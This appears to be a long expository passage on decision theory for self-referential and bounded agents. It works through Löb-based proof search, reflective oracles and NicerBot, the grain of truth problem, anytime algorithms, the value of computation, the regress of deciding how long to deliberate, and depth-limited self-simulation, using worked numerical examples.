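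The theorem covers only agents that have the idealised device and choose in this particular way, in worlds where the payoff depends only on the action and is easy to prove. Benson-Tilsen himself found the chicken rule unsatisfying because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge. He was unsure whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule, and he saw no straightforward way to extend it to agents that reason with probabilities.

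Outside those worlds the rule can mislead. Suppose that action B always pays $5. Action A pays $10, unless it is provable that the agent will not take A, in which case it pays $0. If the agent took A, a sound system could not have proved that it would not, so A would pay $10. But an agent that follows the chicken rule takes B. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Suppose it is provable that "if I take A, I get $0". It is also provable that B pays $5.
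2. The agent would then take A only if the chicken rule forced it to, or if it had also found a proof that A pays some other amount. Two different amounts for A would together prove that the agent does not take A.
3. In both cases it is provable that the agent does not take A, so A pays $0.
4. So if the statement "if I take A, I get $0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is provable, and the agent takes B.

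The agent has judged A by the only situation it could find in which it takes A. In that situation the chicken rule is triggered, which never happens in reality. This does not contradict Benson-Tilsen's theorem, because here the payoff depends on what is provable about the agent as well as on what the agent does. A version of the agent that uses a stronger formal system than the one mentioned in the game's rules avoids this problem, but the rules could be changed to mention the stronger system, which would recreate it.

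### When the default is the wrong action

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent finds a bad proof. An agent can also find no proof, and then its action depends on its default. Suppose the left door pays $10 if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and the right door pays $10 if it is not. Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so the left door is better, but an agent that reasons in Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this theorem is Löb's theorem with a contradiction in place of P. The agent finds no proof of what either door pays, so it takes its default and gets nothing if that is the right door.

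A stronger formal system would help this agent, but more time would not. CUPOD(10) also got nothing when it cooperated by default with DefectBot, but in that case a larger limit was enough. An agent that knows only that its search has failed cannot tell whether it needs more time or a stronger formal system.

A designer also can't leave the choice of default until last, because the default affects the search. Both the default and the search order are part of the agent's code, so proofs about the agent can use them. Testing $0 before $10 was enough to cost one agent $5. DUPOC and CUPOD run the same kind of search and differ only in which action needs a proof and which is the default, yet two DUPOCs cooperate with each other and two CUPODs defect against each other.

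An action that an agent takes when it finds a proof is also easier to predict than its default action. Producing the proof that a search will find is enough to show that the search succeeds, but showing that it fails may take a longer proof than the search allows. If others need to verify that an agent will cooperate, it should therefore cooperate when it finds a proof and defect by default. Critch and colleagues give similar advice to organisations that are about to reveal their inner workings to each other. Two organisations that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to expect betrayal may stop cooperating once they do. Before revealing anything, they should adopt a policy like DUPOC's, so that each cooperates because it has checked that the other will.

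## Can there be a consistent answer when the computation never halts?

When a proof search fails, the agent uses whatever default its designer chose. An alternative is a set of answers that covers every program, including those that never halt, and is consistent with what the programs do when they can look up those answers. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) proved in *Reflective Oracles* that such a set exists, although no computer can produce all of it.

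In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult in a single step. The best-known oracle determines whether a given program halts. An agent with this oracle could predict any ordinary program, but not always an opponent that can also consult it. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle.

### Three rules

The programs can flip coins, so each has some probability of outputting 1 and some probability of outputting 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 could stand for "cooperate". A question to the oracle names a program and a number *p*, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. For a program that is certain to halt, the rules are:

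- If the probability is above *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is below *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

The oracle makes each random choice afresh, so a program that asks the same question twice may get two different answers.

The third rule lets the oracle handle the contrarian program. The contrarian asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, the contrarian outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

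1. If 1 − *x* were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then *x* would be 1 and 1 − *x* would be 0, which is not above 1/2.
2. If 1 − *x* were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then *x* would be 0 and 1 − *x* would be 1, which is not below 1/2.
3. So 1 − *x* must be exactly 1/2. The third rule allows this, and *x* is 1/2 too.

The oracle therefore answers at random with even odds, so the contrarian outputs 1 half the time. This is the true probability, unlike a logical inductor's 50% forecast for a contrarian program, because the contrarian's output depends on the oracle's random choice.

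The contrarian could try to find its exact probability and then avoid it by asking about other values of *p*. These questions can narrow the probability down to any precision, but they never confirm that it is exactly 1/2, because the answers at *p* = 1/2 are random.

A program that does whatever the oracle predicts has the reverse problem. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering no is also correct, and so is answering yes or no with equal probability. The rules allow all three and give no reason to prefer one.

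### Why a reflective oracle exists

A consistent answer for one contrarian is easy to find, but a single oracle has to answer consistently for infinitely many programs, which can query it about themselves and each other. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. The theorem guarantees that a certain kind of procedure leaves at least one input unchanged.

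Imagine a table that lists, for every program, the probability that it outputs 1, and for every question, the probability that the oracle answers yes. Fill it in with guesses, then revise it as follows:

1. For each question, set the probability of yes to 1 if the table's value for the program is above *p*, and to 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any probability is allowed.
2. For each program, look one step ahead. If the program halts with an output, use that output. If it takes an ordinary step, copy the table's value for the state it reaches. If it flips a coin or consults the oracle, average the values for the two states it might reach, weighted by their probabilities.

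A table that this revision can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. Ky Fan's version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers tables with infinitely many entries, shows that such a table exists.

The proof depends on the freedom to choose any probability when the values are equal. For the contrarian, a guess below 1/2 leads to a revised value of 1, and a guess above 1/2 leads to 0. On a graph, the revised value would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal, where the revised value equals the guess. Allowing every value at 1/2 fills the gap with a vertical line that crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

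### Completing programs that never halt

A program stuck in an endless loop takes its value from its next state, which takes its value from the one after that, and so on. No state produces an output that would fix the value, so any number is consistent.

Programs that sometimes halt leave the oracle less freedom. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 30%, outputs 0 with probability 50%, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes whenever *p* is below 0.3 and no whenever *p* is above 0.5. Under the stricter of the two definitions researchers use, its answers switch from yes to no at a single cut-off in the range 0.3 to 0.5. A cut-off of 0.4 splits the 20% probability of running forever equally between the two outputs, and 0.3 gives all of it to 0. Researchers call this reassignment "completion".

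Other programs can use the completed probability without running the original program. If the cut-off is 0.4, querying 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375 shows that it lies between 0.375 and 0.5. Each query halves the range, so ten queries locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. Another program can imitate the completed program by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, making queries until the answers show which side of the cut-off the number is on, and outputting 1 if the number is lower. This procedure halts with probability 1, even if the original program never does.

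The oracle therefore supplies a default for every computation that never finishes. The program's behavior when it halts limits this default but may not determine it, and the program's designer does not choose it. Two naive FairBots that run each other never halt, so the oracle could treat both as cooperating, both as defecting, or one as cooperating and the other as defecting. In each case, the FairBots themselves would still produce no action. To act, they would have to consult the oracle instead of running each other.

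### NicerBot

NicerBot is a version of the grounded FairBot that uses the oracle instead of simulating its opponent. It still cooperates at once with small probability ε. Otherwise, it uses the oracle to cooperate with the same probability as its opponent.

Suppose two NicerBots meet and cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*. Then

*p* = ε + (1 − ε)*q* and *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*.

If ε is above zero, the only solution is *p* = *q* = 1, so both programs always cooperate and get $3 each. For example, if ε is 0.05 and each program cooperated 80% of the time, each would have to cooperate with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 81%, so 80% is not consistent. Against a program that always defects, NicerBot defects with probability 1 − ε.

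The grounded FairBot needs the random stop to make its simulations end. NicerBot would halt without it, because it doesn't run its opponent, but it needs ε to rule out every consistent answer except mutual cooperation. If ε were zero, the equations would require only that *p* and *q* be equal, and the oracle's answers could lead both programs to defect. Any ε above zero prevents this, however small it is, and a smaller ε increases the computation only for the grounded FairBot.

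NicerBot also halts against an opponent that never does, but its action then depends on how the oracle assigns an output to that opponent. A program with a timer can treat the lack of an output as defection, whereas NicerBot may have to treat it as cooperation.

### Agents that choose the best reply

Besides NicerBot, which follows a fixed rule, Fallenstein and colleagues designed an agent that picks whichever of two actions has the higher expected payoff. It can't find the payoffs by simulating its world, since the world may contain similar agents that are simulating it. Instead, it describes a program E and asks the oracle one question about it.

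If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and actions 0 and 1 have expected payoffs *u*₀ and *u*₁, then E outputs 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2. This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. For example, if action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, the scaled payoffs are 1 and 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20.

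Each agent consults the oracle once and then acts, so any program can safely simulate a world that contains such agents.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players could predict each other perfectly and neither chose at random, no pair of choices would be consistent, because the loser would have switched. With a reflective oracle, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. Neither player then has a reason to prefer heads or tails, so the oracle may answer their questions at random.

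A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that their agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their questions obey the three rules. Game theorists usually treat players as separate from the rest of the world and assume they can randomise. Here the players are ordinary programs within the world, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

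A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents both defect and get $1 each. The post *Reflective oracles and superationality* asks whether agents with reflective oracles can do better. Two NicerBots using the same oracle do better because each one's action depends on the other's.

Many games also have several equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Both choosing a side at random is also an equilibrium, but they crash half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. The drivers cannot choose their oracle. If they had different oracles, one could keep left and the other right, even though each oracle's answers were consistent.

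### The grain of truth problem

So far, the agents have known each other's programs, but usually an agent has to learn how others behave. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each of them gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others really follow. This condition is the grain of truth mentioned earlier.

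*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of how easily the condition can fail. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round *t*, or until the other player defects, then defect forever". Whatever probabilities a player gives these strategies, the best reply is another strategy of the same form, so the condition holds. If the players also consider tit for tat, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

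Adding the missing strategy to the list does not solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding one player's new strategy changes the other player's beliefs, and so changes that player's best reply. This reply may also be missing, and adding it changes the first player's best reply again. The list has to contain the best replies to beliefs about the list itself, so this is also a fixed-point problem.

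Leike and colleagues solve the problem by listing every program that can consult a particular reflective oracle. They cannot leave out the programs that fail to halt, because no general test for halting exists. Instead, they use completion to turn every program into a proper strategy or environment. A weighted average of everything on the list is then also on the list, and so is a best reply to that average. The list includes all computable strategies and the agents trying to learn which strategy they face.

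A grain of truth is not always enough if the players also have to learn the rules of the game. Suppose two players do not know that they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The second wins a third of the rounds and could win all of them by repeating tails, tails, heads. But if both players start out nearly certain that they would never win again if they changed their play, neither will try anything else.

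Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis about its world at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and acts on it for a while before picking again. The agent therefore tries actions it would otherwise avoid. If all the players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing close to a best reply approaches 1.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth and colleagues, fills a gap in this work by giving a full proof for the games that Kalai and Lehrer studied, where the players know the rules. The paper also explains why earlier impossibility results do not apply. One of these, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, concerns games like matching pennies with small random changes to the payoffs. A rational player randomises only if both actions are worth exactly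 the same, which is almost never true after such a change. The players therefore stop randomising, and either they fail to predict each other or they miss chances to win.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory does not allow arbitrary changes, because a program has to be able to compute the payoffs. The oracle also affects what each action seems to be worth, because the players' beliefs include programs that never halt, and the oracle can complete these in whatever way makes the two actions exactly equal. This solution therefore depends on the same freedom that leaves some defaults undetermined.

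### Predictors that can predict themselves

Solomonoff induction is an idealised way to predict a sequence of bits. It averages the forecasts of all programs that might be producing the sequence, giving more weight to shorter ones. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) points out that the method assumes a world without other systems as powerful as itself. With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to the class of programs it considers, so it can predict a world that contains itself.

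Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that giving the predictor a reflective oracle also helps it learn rules that cover only part of a sequence. Suppose every second bit repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no computable pattern. The ordinary predictor can fail to become confident about the repeated bits if somebody uses its forecasts to choose the others, though a rescaled version does learn the rule. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor's confidence in the repeated bits approaches 100%.

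The proof compares the predictor with a program that follows the rule on the repeated bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on all the others. This program can get those forecasts from the oracle, so it is one of the programs the predictor considers. The predictor's total logarithmic loss can exceed that of any program it considers by only a fixed amount. The two have equal losses on the other bits, so the excess comes entirely from the repeated bits, and the predictor's errors there must shrink towards zero.

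Kusum also proves that the forecasts are calibrated on every sequence. If the predictor keeps giving the next bit about a 70% chance of being 1, about 70% of those bits turn out to be 1. This holds even if an adversary sees each forecast before choosing the bit. An adversary who always chooses the less likely bit drives the forecasts towards 50%.

Meulemans and colleagues extend this kind of prediction to their self-predicting agents. They introduce the Reflective Universal Inductor as an alternative to reflective oracles. It can consistently predict worlds that contain agents using the same inductor.

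The self-predicting agents can cooperate with exact copies of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fallenstein's agents cannot, because each treats the other player's action as fixed while it compares its options. The self-predicting agents do not need to be told that others are similar, because they give more probability to worlds with shorter descriptions. A world with two agents of the same kind has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, since one program describes both. These agents settle into what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's behaviour is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to other agents' actions. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

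### What a computer can do without the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a contrarian could calculate the probability that the oracle answers yes to the question about the contrarian's output, instead of asking and getting a random yes or no. It could then output 0 if this probability was above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Its output would no longer be random, so the oracle would have to give one definite answer, and the contrarian would do the opposite.

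Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit computable: a program can produce a series of estimates that converge to the oracle's probabilities, but nobody can tell how close any given estimate is. At stage *k*, their method considers the first *k* questions, rounds the probabilities to multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and runs the programs for *k* steps. It rejects any set of answers that conflicts with what the programs have already output. If it can't extend the current set to the next stage, it goes back and tries another. Each stage has finitely many sets, so each choice eventually stops changing, but an answer that has lasted a million stages may still change.

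An agent cannot use a limit-computable reflective oracle to decide whether programs halt. Suppose program T runs another program, P, and outputs 1 if P halts. If P halts, the oracle must answer yes when asked whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If P never halts, T has no output, and the oracle may still answer yes. An agent that gets a yes therefore cannot tell whether T really outputs 1 or the oracle gave a default answer.

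Not every reflective oracle is limit computable. The cut-off for an endless loop can be any number, including one that no program could approximate.

Even a limit-computable oracle would help agents understand each other only if they all used the same one. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

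Sharing an oracle is easier when only a few programs are involved, because their designers can work out the answers and agree on them in advance. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to do this for a finite set of questions, provided the programs ask only questions from that set and there is a limit on how many they ask. They turn the questions into a game whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers, so any method for finding equilibria also finds those answers. If the game has several equilibria, the designers still have to agree on one.

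## When should an agent stop thinking and act on its best answer so far?

Most agents have no oracle, so they must act on whatever they have worked out when time runs out. With bounded proof search, they may have nothing, because a search that stops one character short of the proof leaves the agent with the same default action as a search that never started. Other methods start with a rough answer and keep improving it, so the agent can choose when to stop.

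### Anytime algorithms

Dean and Boddy (1988) named these methods anytime algorithms in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. An anytime algorithm can pause and resume with almost no overhead, gives an answer whenever it stops, and improves its answers predictably the longer it runs.

Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Somebody behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to recognise and react to each object before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but a correct answer is useless once the object has gone.

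A performance profile is a graph of how good the answer is after each amount of time. Dean and Boddy compare several shapes:

- One-shot improvement: the method has no answer until a certain time, and then has its full answer. Bounded proof search works like this.
- Linear improvement: the answer gets better at a steady rate, in some cases up to a maximum.
- Diminishing returns: no second of computation adds more than the one before it.

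The shape of the returns matters when several questions compete for the same processor. Suppose the robot has three seconds for two objects. Successive seconds spent on the first object would add 30, 10 and 5 percentage points to the chance of recognising it, and on the second object 20, 15 and 5. If the robot gives each second to the object that would gain more from it, it spends one second on the first and two on the second, for a total of 65 points, the most any division can achieve. This rule works because the returns diminish. With a one-shot method, the first two seconds might look worthless even though the third would finish the job.

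One-shot methods do well if the available time hardly varies, because a designer can choose one that just fits that time. If the time varies a lot, a robot with such a method has to use its default reaction whenever there isn't enough time for the method to finish.

Russell and Zilberstein later distinguished interruptible algorithms, which can stop at any moment, from contract algorithms, which must be given their running time in advance. The depth-limited FairBot is like a contract algorithm because it receives a depth at the start and has no answer until the simulations at that depth finish.

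An agent can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly, doubling the time for each run and keeping the latest finished answer. Suppose the runs last 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and the agent is interrupted just before 15 seconds have passed. The 8-second run is unfinished, so the agent uses the answer from the 4-second run. If it had known the deadline, it could have spent all 15 seconds on one run. This is nearly the worst time to be interrupted, but the agent still has an answer from a run that took about a quarter of the total time.

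Time is harder to divide between algorithms when one depends on another. If a robot has to recognise an object and then plan how to grasp it, each extra second of recognition gives the planner better information but less time to use it. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys this problem.

### The value of a computation

A performance profile shows how fast an answer improves, but not whether the improvement justifies the delay. Around 1990, Eric Horvitz and, separately, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated computation as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, a 1989 paper by Horvitz and colleagues, bases the value of a computation on how it might change the agent's probabilities. In the simplest case, the value is the expected gain from making a different choice, minus the loss caused by the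 delay.

This example adapts one from *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991). An agent can take $100 or a mystery prize. The prize is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and $200 if it is not. After earlier tests, the agent is 60% sure that the number is prime.

1. If the agent has to choose now, the prize is worth 40% of $200, or $80 on average, so it takes the $100.
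2. A further calculation would settle the question. There is a 60% chance that the number is prime, in which case the agent still takes the $100 and gains nothing.
3. There is a 40% chance that it is not prime. The agent then takes the prize and gets $100 more than it would have.
4. The expected gain is therefore 40% of $100, or $40.

If waiting costs $3 a minute and the calculation takes 10 minutes, its net value is $40 − $30 = $10, and the agent should do it. If it takes 20 minutes, its net value is $40 − $60 = −$20, and the agent should take the $100 at once.

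Yaxin Liu (1999) writes in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, that computing is pointless when the expected gain doesn't make up for the delay, or when no result could change the agent's choice. For example, an agent choosing between a certain $250 and $100 should take the $250 without calculating, even if the calculation would take only a second.

The agent also has to consider a long enough stretch of computation when deciding whether to continue. The first 5 minutes of the 10-minute calculation cost $15 and produce nothing on their own, so an agent that considered only the next 5 minutes would never start the calculation.

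This approach also helps with a computation that may never end. Suppose 10 minutes pass without an answer, and the delay reveals nothing about the number. The agent can't recover the first $30. Another 10 minutes would cost another $30, and would bring the expected gain of $40 only if the calculation finished in that time, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of finishing is above 75%. The agent can decide without knowing whether the calculation would ever halt, but it needs a probability that the calculation will halt soon, which a logical inductor could supply in principle.

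### Deciding how long to think takes thought

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. Dean and Boddy left the time this takes out of their analysis because their scheduling rules are so simple that it is negligible when there are few events. Some of Horvitz's equations include a fixed allowance for the time needed to solve them. Both shortcuts are reasonable if the agent uses a quick formula. Otherwise, it could ask whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on.

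Lipman begins with a 1967 remark by the statistician L. J. Savage. Under the standard theory of rational choice, someone who bets on a remote digit of π has to compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) uses saving for retirement to illustrate the problem. At first the decision is only how much to save. But there are different ways to decide on an amount, so a fuller description of the decision includes the choice between them. There are also different ways to make that choice, so the description has to include choosing between those too. Each addition has the same justification as the one before, so there is no obvious place to stop.

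This regress differs from the endless calls between two naive FairBots because nothing forces the agent to go up a level. An agent that acts without deliberating finishes at once. The regress casts doubt on whether the agent stopped at the best time, since one can always ask whether it chose its stopping rule in the best way.

The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that the agent stop at some level and accept any option that is good enough. Thorstad replies that this doesn't end the regress. The agent still has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to examine the options, and it could deliberate about those decisions too.

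### Choosing the whole program in advance

A designer can instead fix the stopping rule before the agent has to use it. Russell and Subramanian made this idea precise in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They noted that a chess program that eventually finds the right move is of little use if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program that first works out the ideal series of computations for each move may do no better, because finding that series can be harder than choosing the move.

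They therefore compare whole programs. Let V(*l*, M, E) be the average utility that program *l* achieves on machine M across environments E. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher V. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. That program does not have to justify its stopping rule during a game, because the rule is already part of it.

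Russell and Subramanian found the best program for some simple cases, in which the agent has a list of procedures with known running times and qualities. If the deadline is known, the agent should run the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but the result loses *c* in value each second, it should run the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting *c* times its running time.

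If the deadline is unpredictable, it can help to run several procedures in order of quality and use the best answer finished so far. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and an agent with no finished answer gets nothing. Russell and Subramanian use three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds:

| Program | Calculation | Expected value |
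|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure only | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure only | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

Running the 2-second procedure first gives the agent an answer if the deadline comes early, but it also delays the better answer. With these numbers, the two effects cancel out.

The sequence did better in their simulation of a mail-sorting machine, which has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The program's default, which takes no time, is to reject the letter. It then runs a series of neural networks, each slower than the last but more accurate at reading the address. At about 6 letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network with the same default, on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less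 predictable. Russell and Subramanian conclude that a limited agent should probably have "a variety of default behaviours of graded sophistication".

The designer can easily order a short list of procedures, but cannot search all possible chess programs for the best one. The designer also needs to know how good the procedures are and when deadlines tend to fall. Russell and Subramanian show that an agent can learn how good the procedures are from experience. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with its running time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.04. They left learning about running times and deadlines for later work.

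Bounded optimality therefore moves the regress from the agent to the designer, who usually has more time, though still a limited amount. The definition also assumes environments that respond only to what an agent does, so it would need extending to cover program games, where opponents respond to the agent's code.

### Charging for computation

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) distinguishes models that limit how much players can compute from models that reduce their payoffs for computing. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) develops a theory of games of the second kind. Each player chooses a program, and the payoffs depend on the programs' outputs and the resources used to run them. A program that never halts is treated as outputting a special symbol, so failing to answer also has a definite payoff.

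In one game, a player sees a random odd number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and giving up earns $1. The player should always work out the answer if computation is free, but giving up is better than computing if computation costs more than $1.

However, guessing is sometimes a better way to avoid the computation than giving up. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and fewer than 1 in 1,002 odd numbers with more than about 2,900 binary digits are prime. For numbers that large, answering "not prime" without any calculation earns more than $1 on average.

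Penalising computation can also leave a game without an equilibrium. Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors, and the penalty is 2 points for a program that uses randomness and 1 point for a program that does not. Normally both players choose at random. Here, either player could score 1 point more by always playing rock, which does just as well on average against a random opponent. But a player who always plays rock loses to one who always plays paper, who loses to one who always plays scissors, who loses to one who always plays rock, so no pair of programs is stable. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium does exist under certain natural conditions, such as when randomising carries no extra penalty.

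In other games, penalizing computation makes cooperation easier to explain. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, both players should defect throughout, for the same reason that a known limit on simulations destroys cooperation. But a player has to keep count to know which round is last. If the penalty for counting exceeds the gain from a late defection, cooperation can survive. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) applies the same approach to a single decision-maker to explain why people tend to stick with what they already have.

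Halpern and Pass assume that the players already know, from experience or analysis, which program is best, so their model does not count the effort of finding it. This assumption is reasonable for a familiar game, but in an unfamiliar one a player has to spend time comparing programs, and the regress starts again.

### Lipman's transfinite regress

Lipman includes every level of the regress in the model. He starts with the actions an agent can take and the agent's uncertainty about them, then adds every procedure the agent could use to reduce that uncertainty. The agent is also uncertain about the procedures, for instance about how long they take, so he adds ways to reduce that uncertainty too. He asks whether this process ever produces a set of options so complete that another level would add nothing.

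Even an infinite list of levels 0, 1, 2 and so on is not enough in general. A procedure might carry out a computation from level 0, then one from level 1, and so on up the levels for as long as it runs. Because it may need computations from any level, it does not belong to any of them. Lipman therefore adds a level after all the numbered ones, then another after that, which mathematicians call a transfinite continuation.

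Lipman proves that the process eventually reaches a complete set, provided that no single computation can reveal too much at once. The agent's options then already include every way of thinking further about the decision. He argues that the agent must then choose the option that looks best to it. The choice may still be bad, because the agent's view of its options may be wrong.

Only the person building the model has to go through these levels, not the agent. The ordinary infinite list is enough under stricter limits, including a maximum number of steps and finitely many possible results for each computation. Lipman was reluctant to assume a maximum for every problem, because there usually seems to be time for one more computation.

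The theorem shows that an "optimal" way of deciding is not a contradiction in terms, but it doesn't help the agent in practice. It proves that a complete set of options exists without showing how to construct it. It also takes the agent's first impressions as given and does not explain where they come from.

Thorstad doubts that such models describe limited agents at all, because each further level takes much more effort to consider, and the gains soon become small. He also cites Philippe Mongin's finding that one version of the problem has a solution only if the agent takes the same action whatever the circumstances, and so ignores all evidence.

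Thorstad's solution is to judge each level of deliberation separately. Someone who books the first acceptable hotel may be right to stop searching and still have booked the wrong hotel. An agent doesn't need to solve all the levels at once, and the right amount of twelfth-level deliberation may be none. This makes the regress harmless but leaves open how long the agent should spend on the first level.

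### A self-predictor whose answer keeps flipping

Thinking longer is worthwhile only if it produces better answers, and with self-simulation it may not. Suppose two roads lead to a city, and every driver wants the emptier one and uses a copy of the same navigation program. At depth 0, the program picks the left road. At any greater depth, it simulates another driver's copy at one level less and picks the opposite road, so its choice alternates as the depth increases.

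The program therefore picks left at depth 0, right at depth 1 and left at depth 2, and it keeps alternating no matter how deep it goes. If all the copies have the same depth limit, all the drivers take the same road and get stuck in traffic, whatever the limit is.

The performance profile doesn't help the agent decide when to stop here. It is flat if answers are scored by travel time, because every depth of reasoning produces the same traffic jam, and it alternates forever between right and wrong if they are scored against a fixed answer such as "left".

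Since going deeper never shortens the journey, extra computation has negative value from the first level, and the program should stop at once. But it could easily conclude that it should continue, because each simulation predicts that the other drivers will all take one road, so switching to the other appears to save, say, 20 minutes. The same saving appears at every level, and it is never real. A program that continued as long as the apparent saving outweighed the extra computation would use up its whole budget, as would one that waited for its answer to stop changing.

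Lipman's paper touches on a similar difficulty. An agent can cut off an endless procedure after *n* steps and then take a default action. As *n* grows, the shortened procedures become more like the endless one, but Lipman sees no reason to assume that the agent's evaluation of them must approach its evaluation of the endless one.

Random early stops would help these drivers. Suppose each copy picks the left road with probability ε without simulating anybody, and otherwise does the opposite of what it sees in a simulation. If it picks left with probability *x*, then *x* = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *x*), so *x* = 1/(2 − ε). When ε is 0.05, each driver takes the left road about 51% of the time, and a large group splits almost evenly. A single simulation is still a poor predictor of which road a particular driver will take.

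### When a depth limit does give a stable answer

A depth limit does no harm if the simulations would have ended anyway, as when a FairBot faces an opponent that always defects.

If the simulations would not end on their own, the outcome depends on how each level responds to the one below. Suppose every level applies the same rule to the answer it receives, and there are *k* possible answers. By depth *k* at the latest, some answer will have appeared twice, and from then on the sequence either stays on one answer or cycles through several forever. Dean and Boddy, in connection with anytime algorithms, mention the mathematics of repeated functions on finite sets, which covers this situation.

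With only two answers, there are four possible rules:

| Rule | Answers at depths 0 to 3 if the default is "yes" | If the default is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the simulated answer | yes, yes, yes, yes | no, no, no, no |
| Do the opposite | yes, no, yes, no | no, yes, no, yes |
| Answer "yes" regardless | yes, yes, yes, yes | no, yes, yes, yes |
| Answer "no" regardless | yes, no, no, no | no, no, no, no |

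An answer can be stable without being informative, as when copying only repeats the default. An agent can tell the four rules apart by running one level of simulation from each default. If both runs give the same answer, that answer does not depend on the default. Otherwise, simulating more levels will not help.

This test works only if every level follows the same rule. It can fail if the program can read its depth, like the one that cooperated at depths 0 to 2 and defected at depth 3. It can also fail if the lower levels behave differently because they have less time.

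When the answers are probabilities, infinitely many are possible, so the sequence need not repeat. It still converges if each level weakens the influence of the one below. Suppose each copy of the navigation program has a 20% chance of choosing a road by tossing a coin, and otherwise simulates another copy and does the opposite. If the simulated copy picks left with probability *p*, the copy above it picks left with probability 0.1 + 0.8(1 − *p*), or 0.9 − 0.8*p*. Starting from a default of "left", the probabilities are 100%, 10%, 82%, 24% and 70%. They continue to alternate above and below 50%, but their distance from it shrinks by a fifth at each level, to about 5 percentage points at depth 10.

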